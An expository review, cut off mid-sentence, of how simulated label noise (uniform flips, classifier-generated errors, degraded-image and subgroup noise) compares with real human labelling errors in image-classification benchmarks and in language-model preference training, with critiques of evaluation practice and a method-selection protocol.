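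Multiplying the human errors also makes the reference less like real human labels. Annotators all agreed on about a third of the CIFAR-10H images, which leaves no errors to multiply there. To reach 52.4% overall, the remaining images need an average error rate of almost 80%. No crowd produced these labels, so the distances in the last column are weak evidence of how people would behave on a harder task.

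The researchers then compared standard training with four robust methods (Co-teaching, MentorMix, Bootstrap, and a method that models input-dependent noise by random sampling) on classifier errors and on uniform noise at the same rate. On CIFAR-100, most methods were more accurate with the classifier errors. On two tasks with only two classes, telling cats from dogs and finding cancer in tissue scans, most were more accurate with uniform noise. CIFAR-10 gave mixed results. Gu and colleagues suggest that with two classes the errors damage the one boundary that matters, while with a hundred classes they mix up similar classes and leave the other boundaries intact.

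The CIFAR-100 result does not match Lemire Paquin and colleagues' experiments, in which human labels did more damage than uniform noise. The two papers used different networks, methods and noise rates, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but someone using the simulator to predict the accuracy gap on CIFAR-100 might well have got its direction wrong. One possible reason is that the classifiers learned from the official labels. They may have learned that a photograph of a man holding a flatfish counts as "flatfish", which the crowdworkers often did not assume.

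On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust methods usually beat standard training by less when the label noise came from classifier errors than when it was uniform. On ImageNet, none of them was significantly better than standard training. These results match the small gains on real errors in web images and product listings, and are the best evidence that the simulator improves on uniform noise for some purposes.

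Unlike random flips, the simulator can also supply information about the classifier that produced each label, such as how long it was trained, to stand in for an annotator's experience. Gu and colleagues used this information to build a model that corrects labels according to their source. The model needed correct labels for 10% of the training data and often improved accuracy at medium and high noise rates.

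### Classifiers labelling degraded images

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, from June 2026, keeps the classifiers but makes the images harder. Its simulator, CILN, works as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. Degrade every image in one of 15 ways, such as blur, frost, fog or low contrast, at one of three severities.
2. Have four different classifiers give class probabilities for the degraded image.
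3. Average the probabilities to get a soft label, which spreads its weight over several classes.
4. If a training method needs a single label, pick one classifier at random and use its top answer.
5. Attach the label to either the original image or the degraded one.

The 45 combinations have noise rates from 8.3% to 75.0%. Low contrast, for example, hides the details of a dog's fur and snout, so the classifiers may mistake its outline for a black cat's. A stricter version of the simulator keeps only images that all four classifiers labelled correctly before the damage, so any error must come from the damage. The researchers also built 30 settings for handwritten digits and 15 for a table of census records.

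They measure instance dependence with noise transition heterogeneity, or nth:

$$\text{nth} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \bar p_i - \bar p_{y_i} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\bar p_i$ contains the average label probabilities for example $i$, and $\bar p_{y_i}$ is the average of $\bar p_i$ over all examples with the same true class. The measure is zero if every example in a class has the same probabilities. In the earlier cat example, the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.02 for sharp photographs and 0.42 and 0.58 for blurred ones. Each photograph differs from the class average by 0.28 on two labels, so nth is $2 \times 0.28^2 = 0.157$.

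All the CILN settings have a positive nth, which the researchers take as proof of instance dependence. However, a small panel can give a positive value by chance, even when the noise is uniform. If four annotators each gave one answer per image, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, nth would be about 0.05 at an 11% noise rate and 0.18 at 48%. CILN's values at similar rates are 0.070 to 0.081 and 0.140 to 0.171. Its classifiers give probabilities instead of single answers, which should lower the chance level, but a value above zero is still not enough to prove instance dependence. The errors surely do depend on the image, since the classifiers see nothing else, but it is unclear how much of the measured value reflects that dependence.

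The next table compares CILN with Gu and colleagues' simulator. The distances are to CIFAR-10H, and the last three columns give clean-test accuracy in percent after training on undamaged images.

| Simulator | Noise rate | nth | Distance | Standard training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, low | 10.8% | 0.088 | 0.180 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| CILN, mild frost | 10.1% | 0.070 | 0.133 | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
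| CILN, mild pixelation | 11.7% | 0.081 | 0.146 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 70.6 |
| Gu and colleagues, medium | 19.4% | 0.121 | 0.301 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| CILN, moderate snow | 19.4% | 0.127 | 0.227 | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Gu and colleagues, high | 47.8% | 0.152 | 0.742 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| CILN, severe contrast loss | 47.3% | 0.140 | 0.486 | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| CILN, moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 0.171 | 0.507 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

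### What the distances measure

CILN appears much closer to human labels than the older simulator, especially at high noise rates, but its distances nearly equal its noise rates: 0.133 at 10.1%, 0.227 at 19.4% and 0.486 at 47.3%. This is because the CIFAR-10H workers rarely made mistakes. If they had made none, any simulator's distance would equal its noise rate, however it chose its errors. A simulator can therefore look more human just by making fewer errors. Labels with no errors at all would be at a distance of only about 0.05, compared with 0.133 for mild frost.

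The comparison with the older simulator also seems to measure the two simulators against different versions of the CIFAR-10H labels. The average distance between two sets of labels can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Gu and colleagues' noisiest classifiers were wrong on 52.4% of the test images and the CIFAR-10H workers were wrong 4.8% of the time, so the distance between them can be at most about 0.57. The reported distance of 0.742 therefore can't be to the original CIFAR-10H labels. All three of the older simulator's distances match those that Gu and colleagues published after multiplying the human errors, including the margins of error. CILN's distances are consistent with the original labels.

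The same limit means that random flips could be at most 0.149 from the original CIFAR-10H labels at a 10.1% noise rate, and at most 0.521 at 47.3%. These limits are below the 0.180 and 0.742 listed for the older simulator, and only slightly above CILN's 0.133 and 0.486. The paper gives no distance for uniform noise, so it doesn't show that CILN is closer to human labels than random flips are. A fair test would compare all the simulators with the same human labels at the same noise rate, or compare only the wrong labels and the images that have them.

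### When Co-teaching and DivideMix fail

At low and medium noise rates, each method's accuracy in the table differs by less than three points between the two simulators. At around 48% noise, Co-teaching loses more than 20 points when the noise comes from CILN, and DivideMix loses about 12. Standard training, which was already ahead of DivideMix, loses only 3 or 4 points and overtakes Co-teaching. Song and colleagues had expected selection methods to work in general under instance-dependent noise, because these methods don't assume a particular transition matrix. But they warned that the methods could do considerably worse than under uniform noise.

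The CILN researchers give two explanations. One is that a wrong label may match the damaged picture, so the network fits it easily and its loss is small. This can't explain the failures in the table, where the methods trained on undamaged pictures. The other is that severe damage leads to images from many classes getting the same wrong label. With moderate Gaussian noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rises by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of those images show frogs. In the older simulator's noisiest set, the share of the most overused label rises by 8 points. A network can quickly learn to predict "frog" for many kinds of image, and small-loss selection then keeps the wrong labels.

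This is a weakness of small-loss methods, but it may not matter much for human labels. The most overused label that Wei and colleagues describe is "man" in CIFAR-100N, which workers chose about one and a half times as often as they should have, while "frog" in the CILN example appears more than three times as often as it should. The CILN paper cautions that CIFAR-10H doesn't show how people would label severely damaged images.

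DivideMix's failure at high noise is hard to interpret because the method also does badly at low noise. With only 10% or 11% noise, it trails standard training by 13 to 15 points on both simulators. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, it ranked first on every set of human labels, even Worst, where 40% of the labels are wrong. CILN's training sets are smaller, with 22,500 images each, but standard training used the same images and did far better. The paper doesn't report which network the methods trained or for how many epochs, and poor settings are a more likely cause of the low scores than the noise. Co-teaching beats standard training at the lower rates, as expected, so its collapse at higher rates is better evidence.

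### Errors concentrated in minority subgroups

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simulation that chooses which labels to flip by subgroup. One of the paper's datasets, Waterbirds, combines pictures of birds with backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can learn to classify the birds by background. The simulation flips up to 60% of the labels in the two minority subgroups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and none in the others.

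The researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup the model handles worst. Their method, POTER, gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small, correctly labelled set of minority examples. They compare it with KNN-RAD, which corrects labels using the labels of similar examples, then retrains the network's last layer. The uniform columns below give the share of all labels flipped, and the concentrated columns give the share flipped within the minority subgroups.

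| Method, Waterbirds | No added noise | 10% uniform | 30% uniform | 10% concentrated | 60% concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 | 88.1 | 7.5 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 | – | 78.3 |

At 10%, the concentrated noise hurt KNN-RAD less than uniform noise did, probably because it changes far fewer labels in total. At 60%, KNN-RAD failed almost completely. With two classes, a rate above 50% makes the wrong label more common than the right one in the minority subgroups, so the neighbours of a mislabelled example tend to have the same wrong label. The wrong label also matches the background, since a landbird over water is labelled "waterbird". On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the minority subgroup is blond men, KNN-RAD fell less, from 79.4% at 10% to 63.7% at 60%, while POTER still had 84.8% at 60%.

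A uniform test at 30% noise would have picked the right method on both datasets, but it would not have shown how badly the other one could fail. An average over all test images could also hide the failure if the minority subgroups make up a small part of the test set. Annotators might make more mistakes on unusual combinations, but Jo and colleagues offer no evidence that they mislabel 60% of them. The setting is best treated as a stress test for methods that rely on neighbours or small losses, not as a model of human error.

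### The missing test of method rankings

A simulator might not rank methods correctly even if its label proportions matched people's on every image. CIFAR-10H has labels only for test images, so a simulator can match it without anyone training a model on human errors. Small differences in accuracy can also reorder methods with close scores, and most methods had close scores in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

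Neither Gu and colleagues nor the CILN researchers ran their methods on human labels, and no published study appears to compare method rankings on either simulator with rankings on human labels of the same images. The published accuracies allow only a rough check with three methods. On the human labels in Worst, DivideMix came first, then Co-teaching, then standard training. In CILN's setting with moderate Gaussian noise, standard training came first and Co-teaching last, just behind DivideMix. At CILN's lower noise rates, Co-teaching came ahead of standard training, as it did on Worst, but DivideMix came last instead of first. Given the doubts about how the CILN researchers ran DivideMix, its last place may reflect their set-up more than the simulator. DivideMix did come first on the class-dependent noise that Wei and colleagues drew from human confusions.

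Researchers could test this directly without collecting new labels, because the CIFAR-10N labels are public. They could split the 50,000 training images in half, train a pool of classifiers on each half to label the other, and tune the pools until their noise rate matched one of the human label sets. Running Wei and colleagues' 18 methods on the resulting labels would show whether this noise reproduces the methods' ranking on human labels better than class-dependent noise did.

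## How evaluations are run and what simulated noise is still good for

How researchers tune a method, decide when to stop training and score the results can change an accuracy gap as much as the noise does. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested standard training and ten noise-robust methods on images of bowel tissue in nine classes. With 50% noise, at its best epoch, standard training scored 17 points higher under uniform noise than under instance-dependent noise, but at the end of training it scored 4 points lower.

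### Peak and final accuracy

This benchmark draws the wrong labels for its instance-dependent noise from a classifier's probabilities, so tissues that look alike tend to get each other's labels. Ma and colleagues give three accuracies for each method: peak, final (averaged over the last few epochs) and chosen. Chosen accuracy is the test accuracy at the epoch that did best on validation images with noisy labels. It is the only one of the three that selects an epoch using a score someone could compute without correct labels.

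| Method, 50% noise | Uniform: peak | Chosen | Final | Instance-dependent: peak | Chosen | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.82 | 92.99 | 52.25 | 76.63 | 76.34 | 56.54 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 94.60 | 94.31 | 58.84 | 90.36 | 90.35 | 56.23 |
| VolMinNet | 92.97 | 92.81 | 56.92 | 77.18 | 72.17 | 54.03 |
| Co-teaching | 92.78 | 87.67 | 82.79 | 91.93 | 89.63 | 86.54 |

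Uniform flips do little harm until the network memorises them, so they lower final accuracy much more than peak accuracy. The instance-dependent errors had already lowered accuracy by the best epoch. At a 50% noise rate, if nearly all of an image's errors go to one class, that wrong label is about as likely as the right one.

The choice of epoch also affects how methods rank. Under instance-dependent noise, symmetric cross-entropy ranks first of the eleven methods by accuracy at the chosen epoch, fourth by peak accuracy and eighth by final accuracy. Spearman's correlation between the rankings under uniform and instance-dependent noise, calculated from the published accuracies, is 0.48 for peak accuracy and 0.14 for accuracy at the chosen epoch. Both figures are imprecise because each method was run three times and many scores are close.

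Tests of early stopping have the same problem if they use only uniform noise. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes a stopping rule that needs no validation set, and finds that it works better than holding out 5% to 30% of the data for validation. The main comparison uses 40% uniform noise, where early stopping can help a lot. It did not help on the Hausa headlines, because the network learned their keyword errors immediately.

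### Tuning

Researchers who simulate noise still have the correct labels and can use them to choose a method's settings. According to *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), many CIFAR-10 experiments tuned on the 10,000 clean images. The paper proves that a noisy validation set can also select models reliably, but *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) describes this result as covering class-dependent noise in which correct labels dominate. Tuning on clean labels therefore changes little under uniform noise, but under human noise it can hide the difficulty of choosing settings with noisy labels and make the accuracy gap look too small.

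*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) reports a case in which the worse model scored higher on noisy validation labels. On noisy labels for CIFAR-10H images, a network pretrained without labels scored 46.5% and a co-teaching network 45.9%. On correct labels, they scored 65.8% and 69.9%. Uniform noise at a 40% rate would have shrunk co-teaching's 4.1-point lead to about 2.3 points, but would have reversed it only by chance.

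Such reversals may be uncommon. Herde and colleagues tuned 13 methods for learning from crowds on 35 sets of human labels, made from five datasets. Tuning on noisy labels did only slightly worse than tuning on correct ones, and both did much better than default settings. In *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025), a noisy validation set was about as useful for correcting CIFAR-10 labels as 1,500 to 3,000 clean examples. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) found that most methods improved when tuned on clean labels, but its main conclusions held either way.

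Whether researchers tune separately for each kind of noise probably matters more. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) reports that each method usually keeps the same settings for all noise rates and types. *Class Prototype-based Cleaner for Label Noise Learning* (2022), for example, tuned on CIFAR-100 with 50% and 80% uniform noise and used those settings in its other CIFAR experiments. Settings tuned on uniform noise suit it best, so they make robust methods look worse on other kinds of noise and exaggerate the difference between uniform noise and the other kinds.

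Tuning can reorder methods even when the noise stays the same. Herde and colleagues found that, on one set of news articles labelled by crowdworkers, the method ranked ninth with default settings came first after tuning, while the previous leader fell to fifth. If one paper tests methods on uniform noise with default settings and another tests them on human labels after tuning, a change in the ranking is only weak evidence about the effect of the noise.

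### Known noise rates and pretrained networks

Some methods need to know the noise rate, which is known exactly in a simulation but has to be guessed for real data. Giving them the true rate makes their results on synthetic noise look better than they would if the rate had to be guessed. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, co-teaching methods use the true rate to decide how many examples to keep. With 50% instance-dependent noise, co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled tissue images and few of the mislabelled ones.

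Even when given the true noise rate, co-teaching can fail if some classes are rare. On skin-lesion images with 20% noise, it discarded every correctly labelled example of two classes early in training, because rare examples had high losses even when their labels were right. Its final accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 80.0% for standard training. A benchmark with equally sized classes, such as CIFAR-10, would not reveal this weakness.

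Pretraining usually reduces the measured damage from label noise. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, a network pretrained on unlabelled images dropped only from 80.7% to 78.7% when fine-tuned on noisy labels instead of correct ones. Comparing two kinds of noise is misleading if pretraining is used for only one. Shi and colleagues used pretrained features only for human labels, so their gains can't show which kind of noise is harder to overcome.

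### Random seeds and wrong test labels

Using few random seeds adds chance differences to the rankings under both kinds of noise, so the rankings agree less than they should, though neither kind is favoured. In Ma and colleagues' three runs of co-teaching under 50% uniform noise, the standard deviation at the chosen epoch was 5.0 points. Co-teaching trailed standard training by 5.3 points, less than two standard errors.

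A small published error range can be misleading. Kladny and colleagues give ±0.4 points for their CIFAR-10 accuracies, based on 100 bootstrap evaluations. The choice of 10,000 test images alone would produce a range of about that size, so the published range probably leaves out the variation from retraining the network.

Errors in the test labels can hide the damage done by noisy training labels. If the test errors are uniformly random, they shrink every accuracy gap by the same factor. With ten classes and 5% uniform test errors, a 9-point gap would appear as 8.5 points. Errors that follow the annotators' habits are worse because they raise the measured accuracy of a model that repeats those habits, as they do in a noisy validation set.

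*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) cites a 2021 study of test sets by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller for the claim that established benchmarks typically have at least 5% wrong labels. When noise is added to test a detector, finding an error that was already in the "clean" dataset counts as a false alarm. On CIFAR-100 with 10% added noise, the paper's best new loss scored 0.51 on the original data and 0.59 on test images from which people had removed known errors. The training setup also changed, so removing those errors may not explain the whole increase.

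### What four recent papers test

Four papers from October 2025 onward, all about loss functions, illustrate current practice. They are a convenience sample, too small to estimate how common each choice is.

| Paper | Simulated noise | Real labels | Main claim rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kladny and colleagues | Uniform; 10% in the main text | CIFAR-10N, in an appendix | Small training sets with no added noise |
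| Pellegrino and colleagues | Uniform, 10% to 40% | CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N | Uniform noise |
| Shi and colleagues | Uniform and class-dependent, up to 40% | CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N | Mostly 20% synthetic noise |
| Jana and Ghosh | Uniform, 10% to 50% | None | Uniform noise and deliberately altered images |

Three of the four include human labels, but none bases its main claim on them. Shi and colleagues report gains of up to 3.39 points in their abstract. They got that gain on food photographs with 20% uniform label noise, and their largest gain on human labels was 1.48 points.

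Research on crowd labels relies on simulation too. Herde and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies, 14 of which used simulated workers. Nine did no systematic tuning, and none tuned systematically on noisy crowd labels.

### Finding the wrong labels

Some researchers use label noise benchmarks to test detectors, which flag suspicious labels for people to check. Pellegrino and colleagues trained networks with seven losses and passed the predictions to Confident Learning, a method that flags a label when the model gives it a low probability and gives another class a higher one. They introduced two of the losses, piecewise-zero loss and blurry loss. Piecewise-zero loss ignores any example whose label gets a probability below a cutoff. Blurry loss is $-p^\gamma \log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the given label. When $p$ is below $e^{-1/\gamma}$, training with this loss lowers $p$ further.

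The scores below are F1, which here balances false alarms against missed errors, at a noise rate of about 40%. The human labels appear to be the Worst labels, because the best settings for the two new losses match those for CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-zero | 0.912 | 0.801 | 0.745 |
| Blurry | 0.912 | 0.800 | 0.742 |
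| Generalised cross-entropy | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.741 |
| ANL-CE | 0.901 | 0.751 | 0.721 |
| ANL-FL | 0.899 | 0.746 | 0.721 |
| Focal | 0.801 | 0.718 | 0.684 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.769 | 0.712 | 0.700 |

The losses ranked in almost the same order with uniform noise as on human labels. Only focal loss and cross-entropy swapped places, and the Spearman correlation between the human-label results and the CIFAR-10 results with uniform noise was 0.95. But every loss scored lower on human labels than with uniform noise on either dataset. The advantage of piecewise-zero loss over cross-entropy fell from 14 points on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise to 4.5 on human labels.

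If 20,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong and the detector's false alarms equal its misses, it would miss about 1,800 errors at an F1 of 0.912 and about 5,100 at 0.745. A plausible reason for the gap is that networks learn the patterns in human errors and give those labels high probabilities, so a loss that discounts improbable labels does not discount them.

The comparison favours the two new losses because Pellegrino and colleagues chose settings for them separately for each dataset and noise rate, but used recommended settings for the other losses. Even so, generalised cross-entropy came within 0.004 of the best score on human labels.

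Which detector scores higher can also depend on the metric. On clothing images with 10% uniform noise, focal loss scored higher than generalised cross-entropy on F1 (0.831 against 0.737) but lower on balanced accuracy (0.941 against 0.949), which is the average of the share of wrong labels flagged and the share of right labels left unflagged. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) makes detectors easier to compare by having each flag a share of examples equal to the noise rate, but outside a benchmark, users would first have to estimate that rate.

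### What simulated noise does well

Simulated uniform noise is the right tool for checking a theorem that assumes uniform noise. Jana and Ghosh proved a limit on how much such noise can raise the clean risk of their loss functions. The limit contains the factor $\eta/(K-1-K\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate and $K$ the number of classes. With ten classes, this factor grows tenfold between 10% and 50% noise. The limit also gets tighter as the loss parameter $\beta$ increases, but in the experiments small values of $\beta$ (0.05 to 0.1) worked well most consistently. Because the noise was the kind the theorem assumes, unrealistic noise can't explain this mismatch. The limit may be loose, or some of the loss functions may be hard to train with.

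Simulation can also isolate a cause. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, the researchers left out images that were ambiguous even before degradation. Co-teaching still did poorly and standard training stayed fairly stable, so the degradation must have produced the harmful errors. Human labels don't allow this test, because nobody can remove one cause of an annotator's mistake and leave the others in place.

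Controlling the noise rate helps researchers find where a method breaks down. CIFAR-10N offers only three noise rates, about 9%, 18% and 40%. Herde and colleagues varied the rate using real annotators' answers by keeping each example's worst labels, which raised the share of wrong labels in one music dataset from 44% to 87%. But like CIFAR-10N's Worst set, labels selected this way lose some of the realism that makes human labels valuable.

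Stress tests still need a noise rate low enough for learning to be possible. Ma and colleagues included a test with 90% uniform noise and nine classes. If flips never land on the true class, this is just above the 89% rate at which the correct label stops being the most common one. No method exceeded 12% accuracy at the chosen epoch, so the result can't separate good methods from bad ones.

### A protocol for choosing a method

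Suppose a company has 50,000 images in ten equally large classes, each labelled once by a crowdworker, and wants to choose a training method.

1. **Measure the noise rate.** Draw images at random and have several careful people relabel them without seeing the existing labels. They should be able to answer "more than one class" or "none of these". For a 95% margin of error $m$ and an expected noise rate $p$, the sample needs about $n = 1.96^2\,p(1-p)/m^2$ images. With $p = 0.2$ and $m = 0.02$, that is 1,537. Say the company relabels 1,600 and finds 320 errors, so the noise rate is 20%, give or take 2 points.

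2. **Look for common confusions.** The sample has about 160 images per class, enough to estimate each class's noise rate to within about 6 points. If 32 deer are mislabelled, uniform noise would put three or four of them in each wrong class. Twenty-five in "horse" would be clear evidence against it.

3. **Test whether errors concentrate within classes.** Group the images of each class by features from a model that never saw the noisy labels. Compare the noise rates of the groups, then shuffle the marks "right" and "wrong" within each class 1,000 times and count how often chance produces differences as large. Suppose one group of 40 deer has 24 errors, 21 of them "horse". Only 16 of its labels are correct, so the most common label is wrong, and the company should relabel more images like these. A negative result is weaker evidence, because groups of 40 reveal only large differences.

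4. **Compare the methods on the real labels.** Keep the relabelled images out of training. Set aside 400 of them for tuning, especially if step 3 found concentrated errors, and use the other 1,200 as the test set. Give every method the same number of settings to try, and give none of them a noise rate more exact than the estimate from step 1. If exactly one of two methods is right on 10% of the test images, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 1.8 points. Treat anything smaller as a tie.

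5. **Repeat the training.** If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, detecting a difference of $d$ at two standard errors takes about $8(s/d)^2$ runs per method. That is eight runs when $s$ and $d$ are equal.

6. **Add the simulated versions.** Simulated noise needs correct labels for every training image, so this step requires relabelling several thousand more. On those images, train each method on the real labels, on class-dependent noise with the same transition matrix, and on uniform noise at the same rate. Draw the synthetic labels several times. A public dataset with similar classes is cheaper, but then the images differ as well as the noise.

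The company can choose its method after step 5, because a clean test set lets it compare methods on its own errors. Step 6 is worth the money only if the company also wants to predict results at other noise rates or in later labelling projects. If uniform noise produces the same ranking as the real labels and similar accuracies, the company can use it for those predictions. If only the class-dependent version does, it should use that. If neither does, it should collect more real labels before relying on any prediction.

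## Random flips as a stand-in for human error in language-model feedback

Language models learn partly from people's comparisons of answers and partly from rewards for correct answers, and both can contain errors. Researchers often imitate faulty raters by flipping a fixed share of the comparisons at random. No published study appears to compare training on real human errors with training on random flips of the same comparisons at the same rate, so most of the evidence is indirect. This evidence suggests that random flips can help rank training methods but understate the harm from raters who keep making the same kind of mistake.

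A preference label records which of two answers a rater preferred. A reward model learns from many such labels to score any single answer, and the language model then trains to produce high-scoring answers. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences are wrong. Some of these are probably reasonable differences of opinion. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time.

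### Three raters who are wrong 25% of the time

Suppose half of all comparisons have a clear winner and half are close, and the better answer is longer in three quarters of each group. The table shows how often three invented raters pick the better answer. Each is wrong on 25% of comparisons overall.

| Rater | Clear winner | Close call |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 25% of labels at random | 75% | 75% |
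| Errs mainly on close calls | 98% | 52% |
| Always picks the longer answer: better answer is longer | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer answer: better answer is shorter | 0% | 0% |

The first two raters still choose the better answer most often in every kind of comparison, so a learner with enough data can identify it. For the random flips, this is the two-class case of the tolerance theorem. Trained on the third rater's choices, the learner predicts that longer answers win.

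Random flips also destroy information that errors on close calls preserve. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer A beats answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their scores. If a rater errs mostly on close calls, the better answer might win 98% of the time in clear comparisons and 52% in close ones, which implies score differences of 3.9 and 0.08. A reward model can therefore learn from this rater's mistakes which wins are narrow. If 25% of labels are flipped at random instead, the better answer wins 75% of the time in both kinds of comparison, which implies a score difference of 1.1 for both.

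Real raters may resemble all three. Dubois and colleagues' crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time. These figures don't show how many choices were mistakes, since the longer answer may often have been better.

### Simulated raters

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, used only simulated raters for four robot-control tasks, because testing every method on real people would take too long. Each rater compares two clips of a robot's behaviour. One flips 10% of its answers at random, and another follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs mostly on close calls. The two learning algorithms they tested often did poorly with both raters. The experiment can't show which kind of error does more harm, because Lee and colleagues did not match the two raters' error rates.

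Errors that depend on what the rater sees can change which method does best. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulated such errors in similar control tasks. A leading noise-robust method got much worse in some settings, and a method with no protection against noise beat it in most. The paper also used language models as raters and found that the models' errors had characteristics similar to the simulated ones, but it did not test human errors.

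Gao and colleagues did match the error rates. They trained a large reward model on real preferences, treated its scores as the truth, and used it to label pairs of answers from a smaller language model. They then added one of three kinds of error: random flips, Bradley–Terry errors, or errors caused by adding random amounts to the scores. The last two mostly affect pairs with similar scores.

At the same noise rate, all three kinds of noise hurt performance by similar amounts on both tasks, summarising posts and answering in a dialogue. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

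Keeping only pairs with a clear winner improved performance under both kinds of close-call error but not under random flips, which are just as common among clear winners. Someone who tested this filter with random flips would have rejected it. The filter used the same scores that determined which answer counted as better, so it would probably work less well in practice. None of the three simulated raters had a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, so the similar damage they caused is weak evidence about raters with such a bias.

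*AlpacaFarm* provides the best comparison of random flips with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated raters by giving three language models different prompts, then flipped 25% of the resulting labels at random. They used the same methods to train models on these labels and on labels from crowdworkers. The table shows the percentage of the time that the trained models beat a fixed OpenAI model, as judged by simulated raters in the first column and by people in the second.

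| Method | Simulated labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO: reinforcement learning on reward-model scores | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024: pick the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration: train on answers picked this way | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Binary FeedME: train on the preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The published rank correlation of 0.98 includes existing models such as GPT-4, for which only the judges changed. Without those models, the correlation is 0.94, and two of the six remaining models had learned only from example answers.

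This is good evidence for the simulator as a whole, but not for random flips alone, because the simulated raters already shared some human preferences before any flips. They preferred the longer answer 64% of the time, close to the crowdworkers' 62%.

The flips did matter for one result. With human labels, pushing the reward model's scores higher improved the answers at first and then made them worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt without flips did not reproduce the decline, and they made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. Further tests showed that the random flips caused most of the decline in the simulator. Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced over-optimisation, so it is not an estimate of how often people err.

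The simulator predicted the size of the gain poorly. When people judged the answers, PPO trained on the simulated labels won 43% of the time, compared with 55% when trained on human labels and 44% for the model before preference training. Training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt gave 50%, so differences in taste probably explain some of the 12-point gap, and the added variability probably explains the rest.

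*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation with both 25% and 35% label noise. Human errors could be a harder test if they follow a pattern, because every reward model in the ensemble could learn the same mistake.

A single measure can also miss the harm from label noise. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels marking which of two preferences is stronger. For one method, test accuracy rose slightly as noise increased, but the win rate was worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

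### Corrections that assume random flips

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a version, rDPO, that corrects for random flips. Let $L$ be the DPO loss on the reported label and $L'$ the loss with the label reversed. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, the corrected loss for a flip rate $\varepsilon$ is

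$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

A reported label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss therefore gives the loss on the correct label a weight of $[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2]/(1-2\varepsilon) = 1$ and the loss on the wrong label a weight of 0. The correction is impossible at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ because the denominator is zero.

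The cancellation works only if every comparison has the same error rate. Suppose someone applies the correction with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to the three raters above. For the rater who errs on close calls, clear winners get weights of 1.46 on the correct label and −0.46 on the wrong one, which is an overcorrection. Close calls get 0.54 and 0.46, barely different from the uncorrected 0.52 and 0.48. For the rater who always prefers the longer answer, the weights are −0.5 and 1.5 when the better answer is shorter, so the correction pushes the model towards the wrong answer harder than ordinary DPO would.

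*Provably Robust DPO* reports that rDPO handles noisy labels better than ordinary DPO on film-review text and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but its theory covers random flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated flips whose probability depends on features of the example, such as its length. DPO was among the methods most sensitive to these flips, and rDPO was moderately robust. The paper's own method, FA-DPO, did best, but the test suited it because FA-DPO estimates how the flip probability depends on such features.

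Even a method that judges each comparison separately has limited information. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a detector that knows the true score difference $d$ and sees one label. If a flip is as likely as not, the detector's lowest possible error rate is

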